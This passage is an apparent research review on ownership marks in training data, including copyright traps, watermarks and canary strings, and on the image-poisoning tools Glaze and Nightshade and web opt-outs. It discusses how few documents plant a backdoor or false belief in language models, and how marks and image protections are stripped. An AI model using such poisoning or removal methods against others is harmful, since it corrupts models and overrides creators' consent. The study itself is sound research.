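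Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, had much less success with a smaller model trained on far more text. They inserted computer-generated passages, called copyright traps, into public-domain books. A 1.3-billion-parameter model was then trained on a 3-trillion-token corpus that included these books, with each inserted copy used twice. The table shows the probability that a published trap scored better than an unpublished one, where 0.5 is chance. A trap's score is the model's loss on it divided by a reference model's loss.

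| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even the best result does not prove that a model was trained on a particular book. A trap that beats 75% of unused traps on average would have an average p-value of about 0.25. If the results for separate books were independent, an owner would need roughly 13 books to bring the combined p-value down to 0.001. Each book would have to contain 1,000 copies of its trap, totalling 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment.

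The amount of training relative to model size may explain much of the difference between the two studies. BLOOM trained on about two tokens per parameter, and the trap model on about 2,300. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has a ratio close to the trap model's, so small commercial models may resemble the trap model more than BLOOM. The larger Hubble model trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, and 64 copies of a book passage were enough for perfect separation.

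Hashes are also harder to predict than most traps, which probably makes them easier to detect. When Meeus and colleagues grouped their longest and most repeated traps by perplexity, the detection score rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least predictable.

### Marks without exact copies

A mark can also be a fact that is worded in many different ways. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie and randomly chose its country and ingredients. They compared the model's loss on the published description with its loss on 1,000 versions that had other countries and ingredients.

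In a 160-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents, less than 0.1% of the corpus, were enough for a p-value below 0.05. Enlarging the corpus to as much as 1 billion tokens while keeping the model the same weakened the mark. In another test, continuing the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie (roughly half a million tokens) gave a z-score of −5.4. That model had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, but the marked documents came at the end, when they have the most influence.

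Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, needed only one copy of each marked text, because they combined weak evidence from hundreds of texts. A language model rewrites each text several times, with a different secret key steering its choice of words each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest. For each text $i$, the test takes the difference $d_i$ between the model's perplexity on the public version and its average perplexity on the private ones. Over $n$ texts, it computes

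$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation. If the model trained on the public versions, $t$ should be negative. For the same average difference and spread, four times as many texts make $t$ twice as large.

The team continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four marked benchmarks. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data, or under 67,000 tokens. Tests for training on the benchmarks gave p-values from 0.0007 to 0.000007. Without the secret keys, the p-values were about 20 to 200 times larger. Detection weakened as the corpus grew, but hardly changed between 4 and 6 billion tokens.

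In another run, the team detected 500 marked paper abstracts and 44 newsletter posts, each collection about 100,000 tokens long, among 3.3 billion tokens. Authors may want to edit the rewritten text, though. When researchers reviewed rewritten versions of 40 of their own abstracts, they accepted 28 unchanged and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one.

These very small p-values depend on treating every text as a separate comparison, as well as on the random draw. With one public version and five private ones, ranking whole versions could never give a p-value below 1/6. Treating texts separately can give misleading results if one key happens to make text easier to predict throughout the collection. Rastogi and colleagues found no false positives in their own checks. But Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, found that the false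 positive rate across random keys could exceed the stated level.

### Watermarked text in fine-tuning

Some language models watermark their output so that it can be recognised later. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens select a "green" part of the vocabulary, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a second model trained on this output picks up some of the bias. The paper calls such text radioactive because it leaves a detectable trace in the new model.

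If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and the second model never trained on watermarked text, the number of green tokens among $N$ predictions follows a binomial distribution. The p-value for an observed count $S$ is

$$p = \sum_{s=S}^{N}\binom{N}{s}\gamma^s(1-\gamma)^{N-s}$$

The team used $\gamma = 0.25$ and scored 225,000 predictions when they had full access to the model. By chance, about 56,250 of these would be green tokens, and about 880 more are enough for a p-value of 0.00001. A rise from 25% to 25.4% is therefore strong evidence, though no reader would notice it. The predictions must be distinct, because repeated ones are not independent evidence. When repeats were not strictly removed, a version of the test that scored generated text gave p-values below $10^{-30}$ for models that had not trained on watermarked text.

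The second model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuned in three passes over about 14 million tokens. With full access to the model, Sander and colleagues reached a p-value below 0.00001 when 5% of the data, or 700,000 tokens, was watermarked. With access only to its answers, they needed about 10%. If they knew which watermarked texts the developer might have used, 1% was enough with either kind of access.

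More recent methods have improved detection from answers alone. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports strong evidence when about half of the fine-tuning data carried a mark. Huang and colleagues detected marks in much smaller shares of the data. They drew 250 random pairs of words and had a language model edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They then asked the fine-tuned model for 20,000 questions and checked whether the chosen pairs had become more common than the unchosen ones. The random choice of pairs makes the p-value valid, as the random choice of string does in the earlier test.

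They marked 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and fine-tuned four models on each set. The median p-value was below 0.01 in all 12 cases. When they reran older methods, the median was below 0.05 in nine cases for TRACE, seven for STAMP and one for the answers-only version of the radioactivity test. The comparison was not quite equal, because their method used GPT-5 for editing while the others had to use a weaker model whose word choices the researchers could control.

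The team then mixed one marked benchmark with unmarked paper abstracts. The table shows the median p-value for each share of marked tokens in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | 100% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
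| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

As in pretraining, the larger models retained diluted marks better. But 0.7% is still hundreds of times higher than the shares in the STAMP experiment, and the team did not test their method in pretraining.

### What removes a mark

Developers often delete repeated text, which could remove a mark. Most compare whole documents, so a short string in otherwise different documents usually survives. Searches for repeated passages are more likely to remove a mark. In a test by Cui and colleagues, one such search removed about half of the identical 100-token passages they had planted, but missed 10-character random strings because they were too short. A filter designed to detect marks found both kinds easily, based on how often their wording recurred and how predictable it was. The documents about the invented pie passed every filter because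 they looked like ordinary text.

Traps that vary slightly from copy to copy can also avoid deduplication, although *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that quality filters or a determined developer might still remove them. Meeus and colleagues found that the filters they considered did not affect their traps. Quality filters are more likely to remove marks that look like noise, such as the texts in *Winter Soldier*, which a standard classifier rated as low quality. Owners face a trade-off because unusual text is easier for a model to memorise but also for a developer to find.

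Rewriting can remove a mark that depends on exact words. Word-pair marks survived light editing in a test by Huang and colleagues, who deleted a fifth of the words at random and still got p-values below 0.01 for two benchmarks. They do not claim the marks would survive if a developer rewrote everything, and they cite earlier work showing that no watermark can survive arbitrary rewriting. An invented fact should survive paraphrasing better, as long as the new version keeps it.

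Later training weakens marks but does not always erase them. The z-score for Heritage Pie went from −5.4 to −4.6 after fine-tuning on trivia questions. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a radioactive model again on human-written text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence.

An owner may also be unable to test for a mark that remains in the model. The tests for random strings, copyright traps and STAMP all need the model's token probabilities, and many commercial services return only text. Cui and colleagues avoided this by asking their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model about the pie. It named the right country or ingredient 76.5% of the time, far more often than chance. The word-pair test also needs only text, but it takes thousands of answers. For Llama 3 8B, 5,000 were enough to bring the p-value below 0.01 on all three benchmarks.

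### Canary strings

Creators of AI benchmarks use another kind of mark to keep their questions out of training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) defines a canary string as a unique sequence of characters placed in a document or dataset to show whether a model trained on it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has one in every task. Model developers can search for the string and exclude any document that contains it, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if they know about the string and choose to act on it.

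*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string. It adds that Google chooses not to filter by canary strings and uses other methods to find benchmark data. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves, and so also catches copies without the string. The poster considers this weaker and would like developers to do both. Claude's case is harder to explain, because Anthropic's public statements suggest that the company does filter by canary strings.

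A model without web access could hardly produce the string by chance, since there are about $10^{38}$ possible sequences of 32 hexadecimal digits. But many benchmarks and blog posts contain the same string, so reproducing it doesn't show that a model trained on any particular test. Recall of the test itself is better evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes an experiment in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of code from four of 19 benchmark tasks. Neither finding shows how many copies are needed, because outsiders don't know how many were in the training data.

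### Detecting a mark and changing behaviour

Detecting a random string and planting a simple backdoor take similar numbers of documents. BLOOM's hashes needed about 90 occurrences, and the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed between 100 and 250 documents. The marks were much smaller when measured in tokens. The 256 strings of Wei, Wang and Jia came to about 20,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in 250 poisoned documents. The marked benchmarks in the STAMP experiment had under 67,000 tokens each, while the false claims of Slocum and colleagues took 1 to 5 million. These experiments used different models and corpora, so the ratios are only rough.

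Sander and colleagues measured both the trace and the performance of the same fine-tuned models, which allows a more direct comparison. The average score on four benchmarks was 15.8% with no watermarked data, 15.9% with 5% of the data watermarked and 15.7% with all of it watermarked. The trace was detectable at 5% because the test adds up tiny changes over hundreds of thousands of predictions. To change a model's usual answer, the training data has to make a different response more probable than the original.

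But detection is not always the easier task. A thousand copies of a copyright trap added 100,000 tokens to the corpus, and the model was trained on them twice, but the result for any one book remained uncertain. That corpus was more than ten times the size of any in which Souly and colleagues tested their backdoor.

When an owner can see only a model's answers, the amount of marked text needed to prove training is closer to the amount needed to change behaviour. Heritage Pie could be detected through questions because the model had learned to state an invented fact, which is itself a change in behaviour. This took roughly half a million tokens at the end of training, somewhat less than the false claims needed, and no true information about the pie competed with the invented fact.

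## How many altered images does it take to protect an artist's work?

An ownership mark can show that copying took place, but it leaves the model as useful as before. Visual artists can also alter their pictures so that a model learns something false from them. The two best-known tools for this, Glaze and Nightshade, come from a laboratory at the University of Chicago. They target text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to draw what a prompt describes.

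Such a model first converts a picture into features, which are numbers that summarise its content and style. A change most people would barely notice can shift those features a long way. Glaze shifts them towards another artist's style, and Nightshade towards a different subject. Part of the appeal of both tools is that they don't depend on scrapers respecting an opt-out. Scrapers targeted the artists' platform Cara three times in August 2026 despite its "NoAI" tags, according to *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026).

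### Nightshade and the images of one concept

A picture altered with Nightshade might look like a dog to people and have a caption about a dog, but the features a model detects in it resemble a cat's. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested the tool on four models. They trained one from scratch on 1 million captioned images. The other three, including two versions of the open model Stable Diffusion, had already been pretrained on hundreds of millions of images, and the team trained them on 100,000 more. To measure success, they checked with CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, whether the generated images showed the wrong concept, and asked people how well the images fitted the prompts.

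About 100 altered images per concept (a subject such as "dog" or a style such as "anime") were enough for the attack to work in all four models. With 50 images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. An attack using ordinary mislabelled pictures, such as photographs of cats with captions about dogs, needed more than five times as many images.

The team argue that a hundred altered images should be compared with the number of training images for the same concept, not with the hundreds of millions in the whole training set. What a model draws for "dragon" depends mainly on the pictures whose captions mention dragons. In a public dataset of about 600 million images, the word appears in 0.049% of captions, or about 294,000. More than 92% of the concepts they checked each appeared in less than 0.04% of captions.

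The number of altered images needed also rose with the number of clean images of the concept, to about 2% of the clean images. For dragons, that is about 5,900 altered images, 59 times the headline figure but only 0.001% of the dataset. This estimate is uncertain because the dataset is 600 times larger than the one the team used to train a model from scratch.

The figure of 100 comes from fairly small training runs. One hundred images is 2% of 5,000 clean images, and a random sample of 100,000 images from the public dataset would contain only about 49 captions that mention dragons. Three of the four models were also trained on the altered images after pretraining, when planted text has tended to influence language models most.

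Even so, 2% is a low share for a signal that has to overcome competing data. In the experiments on capital cities, false statements had to be about as common as true ones before the models preferred them. Nightshade's images probably work at a lower share because software optimises each one to shift the model towards the same wrong concept.

The damage can spread to related concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" also distorted pictures of dragons, so a user can't always avoid the problem by choosing another word. After the team poisoned 250 concepts in one Stable Diffusion model, the model produced much worse images for prompts in general. Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory, says in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that a model with 500 poisoned prompts can produce only random pixels. But at 100 images per concept, poisoning 250 concepts requires 25,000 altered images.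 Added to 100,000 clean images, they would make up a fifth of the data. No group of artists could expect to reach that share in a web-scale dataset.

### Glaze and the images of one artist

Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning an existing model on a few downloaded pictures, sometimes as few as 20. The size of the model's original training set hardly matters here, because the imitator chooses the fine-tuning data. What matters is the share of those few pictures that the artist has altered.

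Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe how the tool works. It picks a target style $T$ that is clearly different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's, and makes a temporary copy of the picture $x$ in that style, written $\Omega(x,T)$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the original picture that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p$$

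Here $\Phi$ converts a picture into features, and $p$ limits how visible the change can be. The copy shows the same scene as the original, so most of the difference between their features comes from style. An imitator's model trained on the altered pictures learns a style closer to $T$.

The team imitated four living artists and 195 historical ones by fine-tuning models on roughly two dozen pictures each. They surveyed artists, showing them a selection of the results and asking whether Glaze had protected the style. With Stable Diffusion, 94% said it had for the living artists and 93% for the historical ones, compared with under 5% when the pictures were unaltered. Quadrupling the permitted change raised the overall rate only from 93% to 96%, while the share of artists willing to post the altered pictures fell from 92% to about a third.

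Glaze still worked fairly well when much of an artist's work was unprotected. When only a quarter of the imitator's training pictures were altered, 87% of the artists surveyed rated the protection successful.

That test assumes an imitator who uses altered and unaltered pictures together. An imitator who can tell them apart needs only the unaltered ones. If an artist has 200 pictures online and alters 150 of them, the other 50 are more than enough to fine-tune a model. The imitator can identify many of these by date, since nobody outside the laboratory's tests could have used Glaze before its release in March 2023. To stop a careful imitator, an artist therefore has to alter nearly every picture, which established artists can't do for work that others have already downloaded.

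Artists can slowly increase the protected share of their online work by altering each new piece. Among surveyed artists with work online, more than 40% expected the number of their pictures online to grow by over a quarter within a year. If they protected every new piece, at least a fifth of their online work would be altered by then. Over 81% said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less worried about imitation of their older styles.

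### Downloads, surveys and actual use

Glaze had over 740,000 downloads by June 2023. Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, later reported 3.75 million, and Zhao counted five million after 21 months. His latest figure is almost seven million. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. In June 2025, TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* put the tools' combined downloads at more than 8.8 million.

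These counts don't measure how many people use the tools, because one person may download several versions and others may use WebGlaze, which runs in a browser. They also don't measure how many altered images are online, or how many of those survive a developer's filtering and end up in a training set. Nightshade's effect depends on the subjects of the images too, since a million altered images spread over thousands of subjects might not make up 2% of the images of any common subject.

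The Glaze study's survey of 1,156 artists is better evidence of demand for the tool than of its use. More than 88% wanted to use it. Over 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those had already reduced or removed it because of AI imitation, or expected to. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and artists' groups that were already concerned about AI, so the results may overstate interest among artists in general.

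### Attacks on the tools and the makers' replies

Altering every image does not help if an imitator can undo the alteration. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on 18 pictures from each of ten artists, all of which were altered. People then compared imitations based on the altered pictures with imitations based on the originals. If they preferred the imitations based on altered pictures 50% of the time, the protection had made no difference, while a rate near zero meant it had worked.

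Even before Hönig and colleagues tried to defeat Glaze, it performed much worse than in its makers' tests. People preferred the imitation from altered pictures 30% of the time, while the original Glaze results imply at most 10% on the same scale. This was probably mainly because Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a different, widely available program. Their best single attack used only ordinary image-processing tools and raised the typical rate to 40% or more for all three protections. An imitator who tried four methods and kept the best result for each prompt exceeded 50%, though the comparison imitation had only one attempt.

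The two studies also used different judges. Shan and colleagues asked artists, and counted a poor-quality imitation as a success for Glaze. Hönig and colleagues asked paid online workers because most artists they approached were reluctant to take part. They argue that non-artists' opinions matter too, since potential customers may not notice flaws that an artist would.

Glaze's makers have replied to both of the attacks listed on the Glaze website. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that the first attack, IMPRESS (2023), had little effect for artists whose work the model had not already learned well. The later attack worked about equally well for historical artists (42%) and contemporary ones (44%), so this objection does not apply to it.

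The Glaze team replied to Hönig and colleagues that the attack's effect varied considerably between styles and artists, and that version 2.1 gave stronger protection. Hönig and colleagues accept that this version resists the specific attacks they used, but point out that it can't protect pictures already downloaded. Because an artist has to choose an alteration before posting, an imitator can wait for a better way to remove it. The original Glaze study also warned about future attacks. The Glaze team has since released version 2.2.

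Nightshade is vulnerable in a different way, because a developer can look for altered pictures before training. Shan and colleagues tested several filters against it and found them of limited use. But *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) later presented a detector that caught 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. The detector can also remove the alteration, and it works on Glaze.

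A filter this accurate would make the number of altered images needed impractical. For 100 to get through, artists would have to post about 500,000 altered images of a single concept, which is more than the number of images captioned with the word "dragon" in the 600-million-image dataset. This calculation assumes that the detector works as well on future versions of Nightshade as on the version it was trained on.

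Detection can help the artist if the developer deletes the Nightshade-altered pictures it finds, because that keeps them out of training, which is what many artists want. The artist gains nothing if the developer cleans the pictures and trains on them anyway. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use such tools still risk having their work used without consent. Her team hopes to help develop stronger protection.

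Developers can also make the model itself less sensitive to altered images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes a modified image encoder that resisted Nightshade when the researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 images, with varying proportions of them poisoned. Removing alterations has also become easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models defeated six protection schemes and outperformed purpose-built attacks.

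### Effects on deployed models

Nightshade is not publicly known to have damaged any deployed image model. The published evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. Outsiders would struggle to recognise a real case, because a model can draw a subject badly for many reasons and companies rarely disclose their training images. A developer who noticed the damage before release could also remove the pictures or return to an earlier dataset.

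The evidence for Glaze is slightly more direct. The researchers who made it uploaded altered pictures to scenario.gg, a commercial service that imitates a style from a set of examples, and about 92% of the artists surveyed rated the protection as successful. But the researchers chose every picture the service used and ran the test before the stronger attacks appeared.

Neither tool can affect what a model has already learned, as Shawn Shan, the lead developer of both, confirmed to Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI*. He described Nightshade's purpose as giving companies a reason to work with artists instead of taking their pictures. That could work even if no model breaks, provided that checking and cleaning scraped images costs more than licensing them. Accurate detectors make checking and cleaning cheaper, which weakens the incentive to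 license.

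## How much of the web opts out of AI training, and does it change models?

An opt-out only asks developers not to train on content. Unlike Glaze and Nightshade, it does not alter the content. News publishers and other website owners have adopted opt-outs quickly since 2023, but opt-outs work only if developers honour them, and even then a model may not need the withdrawn text.

### Rules, tags and blocks

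Most opt-outs are rules in a site's robots.txt file that name particular crawlers. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and ClaudeBot does so for Anthropic. CCBot collects web pages for Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive is the source of many training corpora, so a rule against it can affect many developers. A site can also use a label called Google-Extended to ask Google not to train future Gemini models on its pages or use those pages to support Gemini's answers, without leaving Google's search results, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

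Site owners have to add a rule for each new crawler, which takes time. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) tracked the crawler rules of news sites that a media-rating organisation considers reputable. In May 2024, 53% of these sites blocked GPTBot but only 7% blocked ClaudeBot. A year later, 53% still blocked GPTBot and 42% blocked ClaudeBot.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a single rule that would let websites opt out of AI training at all four companies. The rule uses ordinary robots.txt lines addressed to AI training in general instead of to a named crawler (Kelley, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*). None of the companies honoured it when they announced it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start early that year, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date (Rijo, *Google,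 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, 2026). Website owners will have to edit their files, because no existing rule counts as the new signal (Sasson, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, 2026). OpenAI describes the shared rule as voluntary and will still accept the older rules for single crawlers (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*).

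The shared rule is not an official standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences, and Kelley submitted the proposal to it as an individual. The group has two drafts of its own, one defining uses such as "AI training" and the other specifying how to write a preference in robots.txt. It had aimed to finish both by August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the version of the definitions published that month, still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) argues that the companies' rule could become the standard in practice whatever the group decides, and notes that the rule has no equivalent setting for search.

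Some opt-outs apply to a single page. Microsoft treats two existing tags in a page's code, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs, but will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. Artists' sites have used a "NoAI" tag, which few other sites have adopted. Registries list opted-out works in one place but, like the tags, work only if developers check them.

A site can also refuse a crawler's requests. Its server, or a network provider such as Cloudflare, recognises the crawler by its declared name or network address and returns nothing. Reuters and Time now block every AI crawler they have not approved, as Southern reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026). Some crawlers serve several purposes, including training and search, so a site that blocks them to avoid training may also disappear from search. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that these mixed-use crawlers make more than a third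 of the crawler requests that Cloudflare has classified.

Regulators have made some of these requests harder to ignore. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to follow machine-readable preferences. New British rules allow Google to fine-tune AI models on publishers' content only if the publishers consent, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*.

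### How many sites and tokens

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of opt-outs in training data. It covered 14,000 websites that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora built from Common Crawl. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these corpora came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the figure was 5% to 7%.

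Two later measurements use different denominators. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) checked FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, against the robots.txt files of January 2025. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites.

| Date | Denominator | Share opted out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
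| April 2024 | All tokens in three web corpora | 5–7% | Longpre and colleagues |
| April 2024 | Tokens from the largest sites in those corpora | 20–33% | Longpre and colleagues |
| April 2024 | Tokens from news sites among the largest sites | Nearly 45% | Longpre and colleagues |
| January 2025 | All tokens in FineWeb-Edu | 8% | Fan and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | 60% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
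| November 2026 | Popular sites with a readable robots.txt file, GPTBot only | 16.8% | AnswerIndex |

The figures for tokens and for news sites count any site that blocks at least one AI crawler, so they overstate what a single developer loses. Among the largest sites in C4, rules against OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens in April 2024, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. How a site opts out matters even more, because crawlers rarely take account of terms of service, which restricted crawling for 45% of all C4 tokens.

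The 2026 figure depends heavily on which sites are counted. AnswerIndex originally reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, because it counted 715 sites that had refused its request for robots.txt as blocking every crawler. Under the official standard, a crawler that is refused the file may assume that there are no restrictions. AnswerIndex therefore dropped those sites, which left 6,368 with a readable file. As a share of all 10,000 sites, the figure would be about 10.7%. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reported in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that nearly 40% of top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt in 2026. A count of sites that block any AI crawler would be higher than a count for GPTBot alone, which may explain part of the gap.

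The share of reputable news sites that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% four months later, then more slowly to nearly 60% by May 2025. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found a similar surge and slowdown among popular sites generally, as well as a small but growing number of sites that explicitly invite AI crawlers.

Robots.txt also doesn't show which sites refuse crawlers' requests. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each news site's homepage under a neutral name, then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They found that 486 reputable sites answered the first request but refused the other two. Fewer than half of these sites also had robots.txt rules against both crawlers.

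### Do crawlers obey?

Kim and colleagues put different robots.txt rules on servers they controlled, watched which pages each crawler requested, and found that compliance varied with the type of bot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe AI bots' compliance in that study as moderate, and note that some violations came from impostors using a known crawler's name. Liu and colleagues found that the major AI crawlers that claim to respect robots.txt generally do.

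These tests mostly cover crawlers that identify themselves. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared crawler names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity had already been in the news in June 2024 for ignoring robots.txt. In July 2024, 26 reputable news sites switched from allowing its crawler partial access to blocking it fully.

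A developer can obey every crawling rule and still train on a page that the owner wanted to withhold. Google-Extended and the new shared rule concern how a company uses a page, not whether the company fetches it. Martin Thomson, an editor of the IETF drafts, explains in *aipref update* that a site can detect a crawler requesting a forbidden page but has no obvious way to check whether a developer has followed a preference about use. An ownership mark in the text can sometimes provide evidence of whether the developer did.

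### Copies collected earlier

A new rule in robots.txt does not remove pages that a crawler has already fetched or change models that have already been trained. Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008 and follows each site's rules at the time of the crawl. FineWeb-Edu is built from that archive, which is why 8% of its tokens came from sites that had opted out by January 2025. A developer who wants to respect current preferences has to check each site's rules again before training.

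Opted-out text can also remain in a corpus because other sites have republished it. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a 50-word sequence with articles from the *New York Times* website. These made up 0.354% of the documents before the researchers removed opted-out sites and 0.267% afterwards. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. A website's owner can opt out only that site, so an author whose work appears elsewhere needs the other sites to opt out too.

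### Models trained without the withdrawn text

Fan and colleagues tested whether opt-outs make models worse by training two 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. One used the full corpus, and the other used only pages from sites that had not opted out. Across ten tests of general knowledge, language and common sense, the full-corpus model averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. Both scored 32.0% on MMLU.

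The second model's corpus was missing 8 billion tokens (8 per cent of 100 billion), a large amount by the standards of poisoning experiments. That is about 19,000 times the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. But unlike those documents, much of the opted-out text probably had close substitutes elsewhere in the corpus.

The experiment is a fairly weak test of what a large commercial model would lose. The second model's small lead came entirely from one test, Winogrande, on which it scored five points higher. On the other nine, it averaged 41.1%, against 41.4% for the first. Both models scored about 20% on a common-sense test with five options per question, which is no better than guessing, so that test could not have shown any loss. Because both models trained on the same amount of text, the comparison shows the effect of a different mix of pages,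 but not of running out of data.

The researchers also simulated a much wider withdrawal by removing 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, which shrank it by about another 4%. A third model trained on the result averaged 42.6%. Its performance did not fall even on questions about political claims and facts that had changed over time, where the researchers had expected news articles to help. They think republished articles and other sources made up for the missing material.

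The compliant model did worse, though, on two narrower kinds of question: those about facts from tables and lists, and those involving false statements written to fool a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model resist false claims.

They then tested whether adding specialised text late in training makes a difference. They took a compliant model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, adding back opted-out pages on one subject in each run. The table shows its accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and on a second set of questions about public health and science.

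| Opted-out text added back | PubMedQA | Health and science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 44.5% |
| News | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6% | 45.6% |
| Medicine | 63.0% | 46.9% |

Medical pages raised the two scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. This is the main evidence, though modest, that opt-outs harm specialised knowledge. Adding mathematics and science raised the second score by 1.1 points. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion training tokens in total, medical pages lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points and raised the other by 0.6. In both versions, adding news did not improve accuracy on questions drawn from Reuters articles.

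Withdrawing a publisher's text had a more direct effect on how much of it a model reproduced verbatim. When Fan and colleagues gave the first two models the opening of *New York Times* articles, the compliant model's longest match with the original was 8% shorter on average. The compliant model also answered slightly fewer questions about the articles correctly (27.5% compared with 28.9%), but with 1,000 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

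Larger models may lose more than smaller ones when sites opt out of training. Fan and colleagues leave this question open, but other experiments give some reason to expect it. Rare facts are the most likely to disappear when a few sites withdraw, and under the threshold law of Gu and colleagues, a small model may never have learned them anyway. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering out a subject weakened larger models more than smaller ones.

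### Facts on many pages and facts on one

A simple calculation shows why a fact can outlast many opt-outs. Suppose that it appears on $n$ pages and that each page opts out independently with probability $q$. The probability that every page disappears is

$$P(\text{all gone}) = q^n$$

If a fact appears on five pages and each has a 25% chance of opting out, the chance that all five opt out is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%. But a model may need more than one page to learn the fact, so the table also gives the chance that fewer than three remain.

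| Chance that each page opts out | All five pages gone | Fewer than three left |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 60% | 8% | 68% |

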